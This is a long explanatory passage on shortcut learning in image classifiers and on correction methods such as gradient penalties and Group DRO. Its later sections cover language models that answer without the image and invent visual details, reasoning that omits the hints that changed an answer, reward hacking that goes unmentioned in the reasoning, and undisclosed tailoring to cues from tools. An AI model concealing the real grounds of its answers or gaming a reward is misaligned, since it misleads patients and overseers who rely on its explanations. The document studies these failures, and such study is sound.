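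The penalty is easiest to follow in a logistic model with two categories, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability *p* for one of the categories. Let one marked feature have weight *w*. If the feature rises slightly, ln *p* changes at the rate (1 − *p*)*w* and ln(1 − *p*) at the rate −*pw*. The two rates add up to (1 − 2*p*)*w*, so the penalty for one example is

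λ(1 − 2*p*)²*w*².

With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 2, the penalty is λ × 0.64 × 4 = 2.56λ. If training reduces *w* to 1 while other features keep *p* at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.64λ.

At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero, however large the weight, even though this is where a marked feature has most influence on the probability. The probability changes with the feature at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, which for *w* = 2 is 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.18 at *p* = 0.9. The lack of a penalty at *p* = 0.5 does little harm in a logistic model, since the same weight applies to every example and the penalty on confident predictions keeps it small. A neural network can respond to a feature differently in different images, so it could in principle ignore the hospital's marker in clear cases and still use it in borderline ones.

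The formula also helps explain why Ross and colleagues found that networks did no better than guessing when λ was too large. The classifier can remove the penalty by giving every example a probability of 0.5.

Developers usually choose a number like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples held back for such decisions. If the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data, the best accuracy may come from having no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are roughly equal in size. In their experiments, this usually meant a λ of 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

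### Decoy digits

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a planted cue, a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so it fell from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9 and revealed the digit. In the test images, the brightness was random.

On digits without squares, the network got 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right. With the squares, it got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the team marked the pixels in the squares and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without squares.

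This is a favourable case because the team knew exactly which pixels to mark and marked them in every image. Handwritten digits also rarely reach the corners, so the penalty did not deprive the network of useful information.

Another experiment needed far fewer marked examples. A network sorted 5-by-5-pixel pictures into two categories. In one category, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. Pictures in the other category had neither property. Without marks, the network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the total, made it use the top-row rule instead. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough.

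### When nobody knows what to mark

Ross and colleagues also offer a variant, called find-another-explanation, that needs no marks in advance. They train a network normally and then mark, for each example, every feature whose gradient is at least about two thirds as large as the largest one. They train a new network with those marks, add marks for the features it relies on most, and repeat. This produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and an expert picks the most sensible one.

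On the decoy digits, the second network in the series already matched the 96% baseline, though by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again. On the 5 by 5 pictures, the second network learned the top-row rule. The third could use neither rule without a heavy penalty and did no better than guessing, which suggested there were no more rules to find.

The procedure steers each new network away from whatever features the previous one used, including core features. If the first network had recognised the digits by their shape, the procedure would have pushed the second towards the squares. Somebody still has to inspect the networks and judge which ones rely on legitimate features. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to this because shortcuts raise them.

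### Plasters, leaves and lungs

Minimising a penalty on gradients requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory in a large network. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid this with contextual decomposition. This method splits the network's output score into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the rest. It computes both parts layer by layer, alongside the ordinary forward calculation. During training, the penalty pushes β towards zero for marked groups.

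The team tried this on skin photographs. About half of the photographs of harmless lesions show a coloured patch, such as a plaster, but none of the photographs of cancers do. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on the patches to classify lesions as harmless. The scores below are for test images without patches.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 |
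| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 |

The new penalty did best, but only slightly better than the much simpler method of leaving out the images with plasters. The older penalty did badly, but it was at a disadvantage because memory limits forced the team to use small batches and try few settings. The most serious mistake would be to miss a cancer with a plaster next to it, and the test can't show whether any of these networks would do so, because no cancer in the collection has a plaster.

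An expert can also correct a network while it is training. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the network picks an example and presents its answer with a heatmap. If the answer is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks the irrelevant part. The developer can then apply the penalty of Ross and colleagues at the last image-processing layer instead of at the pixels, or add counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked part changed and the label kept. Counterexamples work with any kind of classifier. The surgical team that pasted instruments at random positions used much the same idea.

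Schramowski and colleagues tested counterexamples and the gradient penalty on small pictures of clothing with decoy squares, using a simulated expert that made no mistakes. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty.

The main application was detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves, using images that record many wavelengths of light. The network was right 99% of the time, which seemed too good for such a hard task, and heatmaps suggested that it was using the gel on which the leaves lay. When it was trained with a penalty for relying on the background, accuracy fell to 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average, so that it no longer helped to identify infected leaves. With one choice of average, the original network scored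 50% and the corrected one 82%, and with another they scored 81% and 87%. The original network had clearly depended on the gel, but how much the correction appears to help varies with what replaces the background.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to produce heatmaps that resemble lung outlines. A second network learns to tell the heatmaps from real outlines, and the classifier learns to produce heatmaps that the second network can't distinguish from them. For one common network, the F1-score rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%.

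This is weak evidence that the classifier relies on better features. All the images came from one collection, and the team did not test the classifier on images from elsewhere. They also added rotated, flipped and blurred copies of images from the smaller categories before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so versions of the same X-ray may be in both. The outlines enclose the whole lungs, so a heatmap can match them without highlighting any disease.

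A sequel, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), replaces the second network with a penalty that applies only if more of the heatmap lies outside the lungs than inside. It reports a rise from 0.899 to 0.931. Before any correction, well over half of the heatmap was already inside the lungs on average, so this penalty would be zero for a typical image. The gain may come from another term in the method, which discourages dependence on texture, shape or brightness alone. For two of the four categories, the paper reports the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the earlier paper despite using a different training method, so it adds little independent support.

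### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Ross and colleagues argued that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, constraining the explanation should change the behaviour. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether this holds in practice. They expected a network with better heatmaps to do better on new data, but found evidence against this.

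The study used two tasks. The first was to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from NIH and the Spanish PadChest collection. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the test data reversed these proportions. The team marked the edges of the images, where the two sources differed visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. For this task, the team marked everything outside boxes drawn around the signs of disease.

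They compared five ways of using the marks:

- shuffling the marked pixels in the training images
- ActDiff, which penalises any difference between the network's internal representations of the original image and the shuffled one
- an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell those two representations apart and the first learns to prevent it
- GradMask, a penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two categories' scores
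- the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

In a logistic model, the gradient that GradMask penalises is simply the weight *w*, so this penalty does not vanish at *p* = 0.5.

The table gives the AUC on the reversed test. "Overlap" measures how well the heatmaps match the unmarked area, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
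| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The heart results give some evidence that better heatmap overlap goes with a higher AUC, because the two methods that greatly improved the overlap also raised the AUC a little. But shuffling raised the AUC most and hardly changed the overlap. Its results varied a lot between runs, however. The pneumonia task showed no such connection. ActDiff improved the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its heatmaps got worse, and GradMask had better heatmaps than ordinary training but did no better than guessing.

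One explanation is that the shortcut was also present in the unmarked area. The beam's direction changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, and none of these methods prevents a network from using a shortcut inside the boxes. Another is that the heatmaps are poor evidence of what the network uses, as Adebayo and colleagues found with planted tags. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used small training sets and extreme reversals. In artificial images with a shortcut confined to one corner, better heatmaps were associated with better predictions.

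All five methods raised the AUC in the pneumonia task, though the penalty of Ross and colleagues raised it by only 0.01, so the study doesn't show that marking is useless. But the results do mean that a developer can't confirm a repair by looking at the heatmaps, and has to test the classifier on cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Viviano and colleagues could even use such cases to choose their settings, because they had reversed the shortcut in the validation set too. A developer without such cases would probably get worse results.

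### Artifacts with no fixed location

A mask on pixels can't isolate a shortcut like the direction of the beam or the colour of a tissue stain, because the shortcut affects the same pixels as the core feature. Anders and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in 2022, which Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). The developer collects images from one category, some with the shortcut and some without, and finds the direction in which the shortcut shifts the numbers in one layer's representation of them. The method then removes that direction from every image's representation.

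Let *a* be an image's representation, *v* the artifact's direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* the average representation of images without the artifact. The corrected representation is

*a* − (*v*·*a*)*v* + (*v*·*z*)*v*.

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, and the artifact affects only the second, so *v* = (0, 1). If images without the artifact average (2, 1), an image with the representation (3, 5) becomes (3, 1). The second number is now 1 for every image, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart.

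The correction leaves the core feature intact only if the artifact and the core feature have perpendicular directions. If the core feature pointed along (0.8, 0.6), the correction would remove the 0.6 component along with the artifact and leave only the 0.8. The correction also applies to every category, even one for which the supposed artifact is a legitimate clue.

In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues turned the same idea into a penalty. They add the square of the network's gradient in the direction *v* to the loss, so the network learns to respond less to the artifact. This resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses a direction inside the network instead of a set of pixels.

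### Labelling groups instead of features

In other methods, the developer labels each training example with its group, such as "waterbird on land", and trains the classifier to do well on every group. These methods require no heatmaps or marks on the image.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, changes what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises

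max<sub>g</sub> (average loss in group *g*),

so an improvement on landbirds in forests counts for nothing while the network is failing on waterbirds in forests. In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups and gives more weight to those with larger past losses.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the few exceptions, because then no group has a high training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early. Networks also tend to do worse on new images from small groups, so the researchers added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of examples in the group and *C* is a number the developer chooses. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the roughly 3,490 landbirds on land.

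Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues called deep feature reweighting, takes less computation because the developer keeps a network that has learned a shortcut and retrains only its final layer, on a small set with equally many examples from each group. The method depends on the earlier layers having learned the core feature and the final layer giving it too little weight. When this is true, a small balanced set can be enough. The method could not have fixed Shah and colleagues' networks if those had never learned the complex features.

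Neither method forbids the use of a feature. A network trained with Group DRO can keep using the background as long as it does well on every group. That may be enough if the objection to the background is that it is unreliable. But if a rule forbids using a feature, as with sex in the pension case, equal accuracy for men and women doesn't show that the classifier ignores sex.

### A comparison with very little data

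Researchers usually test their own method against a few others, on data of their choice. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under the same conditions, which they made deliberately hard. They used five image collections:

- artificial squares, in which the brightness of the background was the shortcut
- faces to sort by whether the person was smiling, with a watermark that was fainter or bolder
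- faces to sort by hair colour, with the person's sex as the shortcut
- tissue samples to check for cancer, with a colour tint that revealed the hospital
- ovarian follicles to sort by stage of growth, with their size as a natural shortcut.

They made two versions of each of the first four, with different patterns of correlation, for a total of nine datasets. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each of the smallest groups, in which the shortcut suggested the wrong label, had only eight training and two validation images.

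The methods were Group DRO, last-layer retraining, removal of an artifact's direction, Dreyer and colleagues' penalty, and counterfactual knowledge distillation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes a small, realistic change to each image that flips the classifier's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If the change has only faded the watermark and the person is still smiling, the method adds the altered image to the training data with the label "smiling". The table shows each method's average result over the nine datasets. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

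| Method | Mean accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the artifact's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on the artifact's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The three methods that grew out of research on explanations did better on average than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best mean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But it gave no improvement on one version of the tissue samples, where last-layer retraining came first.

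The ranking should be read with some caution. Bender was one of the inventors of the winning method. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave the method information the others lacked, although in practice a human expert might serve as the teacher. The conditions also hurt last-layer retraining. Its inventors recommend using fresh images for the final layer, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 reused images correctly, so there was little to learn from them. Last-layer retraining did better on the follicles, where it had 372 images. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

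The results were less reliable without correct group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to produce labels with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. It worked almost perfectly on the artificial squares but gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On one version of the smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to a group that should have had 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. When SpRAy's labels replaced the correct ones, accuracy on the follicles with Dreyer and colleagues' penalty fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

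Choosing the settings was just as hard. When a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a developer who tries hundreds of settings will find some that get both images right by luck. The smallest follicle groups had more than two validation images, but the choice was still unreliable. Selecting by validation accuracy led to a version of direction removal that scored 76.6% on the test, when changing only how the direction was estimated would have given 81.1%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings to choose, so a poor choice of this kind is less likely.

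### Who marks, and what they miss

Someone has to mark the features, and their mistakes carry over to the model. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model. To find the patches in their skin photographs, they used a rule that flags areas whose colour differs substantially from what they call typical Caucasian skin. On photographs of people with darker skin, the same rule might mark healthy skin, or the lesion itself, as something to ignore.

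Unmarked shortcuts are a bigger problem because the model can rely on them instead. Suppose two features carry exactly the same information about the hospital, and the developer marks only one. A logistic model can move all the weight from the marked feature to the other without changing its outputs, and the penalty disappears. Zech and colleagues found many such duplicates in real X-rays, so marking the metal token would probably change the heatmap more than the diagnosis.

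Group labels also miss shortcuts that nobody has labelled. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for the shortcuts they had planted, it sometimes sorted the images by other features, such as a black bar across some of the tissue samples or the background colour behind the faces. Balancing the groups by hospital or sex does not address those features. Labelling every suspected shortcut also soon becomes impractical, because two categories and three yes-or-no features already make 16 groups, some of which may be empty.

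Marks can also cover some of the evidence along with the shortcut. For example, surgical ink may lie on top of a mole, and a surgeon's instruments are usually in the zone that is safe to cut. A penalty lets the classifier keep using a marked area if it is useful enough, but then the classifier can also keep using the shortcut.

Still, the marks are a record of which features the developer decided should not affect the output, and ordinary training often leaves no such record. An overseer can dispute the developer's decision, or change a marked feature and check whether the output changes.

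### The cost in accuracy

Most of these methods lower the score on an ordinary test. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on the beet leaves, and Schramowski and colleagues saw it fall from 78% to 73% on photographs that included horses with the source tag. A drop like this may be a good sign, because if the shortcut still works on the test images, a classifier that stops using it loses the points it gained from it. Similarly, replacing the marker rule with a classifier that examines the lungs would lower the score at hospitals A and B by five points.

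The drop in performance is more worrying when the shortcut never helped. Viviano and colleagues repeated the pneumonia task with the beam direction unrelated to the disease. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76 and the two gradient penalties reached 0.75, but the adversarial method fell to 0.65, ActDiff to 0.60 and shuffling to 0.50. These three had done best when the shortcut was reversed, yet without a shortcut they lost more useful information than the gradient penalties did. A developer who isn't sure that a shortcut exists may do better with a gentler method, such as a gradient penalty.

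If a forbidden feature predicts well everywhere, as sex does in the pension case, removing it brings no gain on external tests to offset the lost accuracy. A pension model that ignores sex will predict lifespans a little less accurately wherever it is used. The reason to accept that loss is the rule against using sex.

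## Correct answers from language models on unsound grounds

An image classifier outputs only a category or a score, so an auditor has to infer what the output was based on. A language model can also state reasons. Given an X-ray, it can write that there is fluid in the left lung and that the patient therefore probably has pneumonia. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text reliably recorded what drove the answer, auditors would have much less need for heatmaps.

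But training shapes the text as it shapes any other output. A model could diagnose the patient at hospital A from the marker and then write a flawless account of the fluid in her lung. The diagnosis would be correct and the text would give a justifying reason, but it would omit the operative ground, which was the marker. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) compares this to Clever Hans. Training that rewards good explanations may make models better at sounding careful without making their computation any more visible.

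### Answering without the image

The simplest way to test a stated reason about an image is to remove the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with six benchmarks, three of them medical, without changing the questions or telling the models that anything was missing. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

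This ratio somewhat overstates how much the models got from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with images and 45% without. It keeps 75% of its accuracy without the images, but guessing alone would keep 42%. Still, a model that scores well above chance without the image must be getting some information from the wording.

The models' explanations are more worrying than their scores. On a separate set of questions with missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For most models this rose to 90–100% when the prompt included instructions common in benchmark testing. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages, and found no noticeable difference between them and descriptions of real images. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200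 times each, without supplying the images. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers, so a patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could be told that it shows cancer.

To test how much the text alone reveals about the answers, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of images it could not receive. Neither its score nor its explanations would reveal that it is a pure Clever Hans predictor.

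Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, searched 7,706 questions from six medical collections for cues to the correct answer. Open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. One cue was that the correct option was sometimes longer or more specific than the others. When the team rewrote 306 such questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models switched mainly to wrong options that the team had edited, which suggests that the difference had influenced them, although the edits may also have made those options more plausible.

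Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2%. That is far below the score expected from guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions, probably because the selection favoured questions that models got wrong without the image. The low score therefore partly reflects how the questions were selected, and the team sensibly describes the set as having fewer shortcuts rather than none.

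Swapping an image is a better test of whether a model uses it than removing the image, which shows only whether the model needs it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one for which the right answer was the opposite. One model answered "yes" whatever it was given. Four others did use the image, but they kept about half of the answers that had been correct for the original X-ray, so the finding they were asked about cannot have decided those answers.

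### Grading the explanation

A grader can score a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *OpenMedReason* (2026) did this for five models, scoring the reasoning against a checklist for each question, and repeated the test with blank images. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, while the reasoning score fell by 30–51%. Grading the reasoning therefore catches some right answers that the image did not support, because these checklists cover what is visible in the image and invented descriptions often get that wrong.

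It works less well when the description happens to be true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether answers changed when the image did. One model, trained on medical images with reinforcement learning (trial and reward), made claims about the image in 70% of its responses. In 61% of those responses, it gave the same answer regardless of the image. Some of the claims may have been accurate, but they didn't affect the answer.

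*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, scores for the diagnosis and for the clinical reasoning correlated strongly (0.85), and the study concludes that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". The correlation is evidence that the models did not generally support correct diagnoses with generic or irrelevant reasons. But the models wrote the reasoning to justify their diagnoses, and graders compared it with what experts had written. A model that reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut could still give the standard reasons for it and score well on both, so the correlation does not show whether the stated reasons led to the diagnosis.

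### Models of late 2026

Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025. Several generations have replaced them since, and current models may no longer have the problem.

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including some released in the second half of 2026, on 522 questions about everyday images and videos. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos, it scored 6.6% and got only four questions right on all three attempts. Most of these correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up details to support it.

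The drop from 70–80% is large, but the benchmark changed as well as the model. These questions require a written answer instead of a choice from a list, and reviewers had thrown out about 85% of the original candidates. The drop may be due more to a well-made benchmark than to a better model. The invented details suggest that the model still described missing images.

There is less evidence on medical images. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models could judge whether the anatomy in two medical images lined up. The models can therefore use such images when a task requires it, but they may not when the wording offers an easier way to answer. Similarly, one of Shah and colleagues' networks could tell cars from trucks but ignored them when a digit was enough.

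*TeleMedBench* (2026) tests models in simulated online consultations. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 23.4% of cases with images available and 22.4% with text only. The small gap is very weak evidence about whether the model relied on the images it had, because most of the cases have no images, the two figures share the same runs for those cases, and the text-only figure leaves out 39 cases that cannot be solved without an image.

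### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant a cue in a question, as they did with coloured digits, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
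4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how researchers have tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models with suggested answers from a supposed expert, or with worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The answers shifted, but the explanations did not mention the cause. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had taught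 models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose full reasoning is available to researchers, using 498 questions and similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

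| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but this is poor evidence that models have become more honest, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, had a rate of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since a second way of scoring the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts gave 94.8%. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

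A person who reads only the final answer will learn much less about the hint than one who also reads the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are also usually short and leave out most of the working, which could explain part of it.

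Because Young's hints were always wrong, the test measures how models explain wrong answers. Models may be less likely to admit using a hint when it gives them the right answer, which is closer to the subject here. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logic puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern is general, the usual hint tests underestimate how often models fail to acknowledge the hints behind their correct answers.

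### Hints that arrive through a tool

Language models increasingly work as agents that search files, read emails and call other programs, so a cue can reach them from outside the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The cues revealed the user's preferences, for instance that the user was politically conservative, and appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. In either location, the preference was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

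The team asked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the cue. Let *F* be the share of answers that followed the preference, and *V* the share of those for which the reasoning recorded the decision. The share of all answers that were tailored without any record is then

*U* = *F*(1 − *V*).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, *U* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one answer in five.

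All 15 models recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 0.07. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message.

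The study's questions were about matters of opinion, so it measures undisclosed tailoring rather than shortcuts to correct answers. But a medical agent that looks up a patient's records also gets most of its information through tools. If the same pattern holds there, its reasoning would be least complete about the facts a doctor reading the conversation is least likely to have noticed.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

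When a hint changes a model's answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that mattered. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an incomplete explanation can still describe part of what happened, so the omission doesn't show that the whole explanation was made up afterwards and had no effect on the answer.

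They ran the hint test on three fairly small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the explanations failed it. They then ran other tests on the failed explanations. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In these cases, the reasoning had clearly contributed to the answer.

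Another test separates two routes by which a hint can work. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, *q* the original question, *q*<sub>h</sub> the question with the hint, *c* the original reasoning, and *c*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning written in response to *q*<sub>h</sub>. Then

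- direct effect = *p*(*q*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*q*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*q*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*q*, *c*).

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 5%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint and inserting the new reasoning, which never mentions the hint, raises the probability to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence here comes through the written reasoning.

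Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect in all three models on every task, so the reasoning did influence the answers. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that the model chose its answer first and then wrote reasons for it.

This corrects an exaggerated reading of the hint tests, but it is limited comfort to anyone relying on the explanation. An indirect effect means that the hint steered the reasoning and the reasoning steered the answer. A reader would see an argument that really did influence the result, and would still not learn what had tilted the argument. For a patient whose diagnosis came from the hospital's marker, the omission is what matters. (Whether reasons composed after the fact can justify a decision anyway is a separate question.)

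Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They see this as evidence that the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The argument is weak because repeated sampling raises even a small chance. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 89%. A doctor would also normally get only one explanation.

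*Thought Branches* (2025) traces the effect of an unmentioned hint in more detail by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the resulting answers with and without the sentences that the hint encouraged. This can distinguish one badly flawed step from a slight bias that builds up over many reasonable-looking steps. A reader might catch the flawed step but would have much more trouble noticing the bias.

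### Rewarding answers or steps

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, so what they choose to reward affects how often right answers come with wrong reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two basic kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

R<sub>out</sub> = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps:

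R<sub>proc</sub> = r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. An outcome reward gives it full marks and makes the same trick more likely next time. A process reward can penalise the crossing-out even though the answer is right.

Correct answers with invalid reasoning are more common when it is easy to be right by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that they were extremely rare on a set of mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, but frequent when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. A yes-or-no diagnosis resembles the second task, since a random guess is right half the time. Outcome rewards that work well for mathematics could therefore reinforce a lot of bad reasoning in medicine.

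Process rewards have a longer history in mathematics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, with showing that feedback on individual steps can improve reasoning. A program can check a final number, but developers usually train a second model to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this scoring model can be biased and that the model being trained can learn to exploit it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step scores may favour fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), they can also encourage needlessly long reasoning.

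Some methods combine answer checking with step scoring. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use step scores only to choose which attempts to train on. They keep correct answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. This tends to remove correct answers reached through poor reasoning, so training no longer reinforces them. They report better final answers and intermediate steps than with the methods they compared against.

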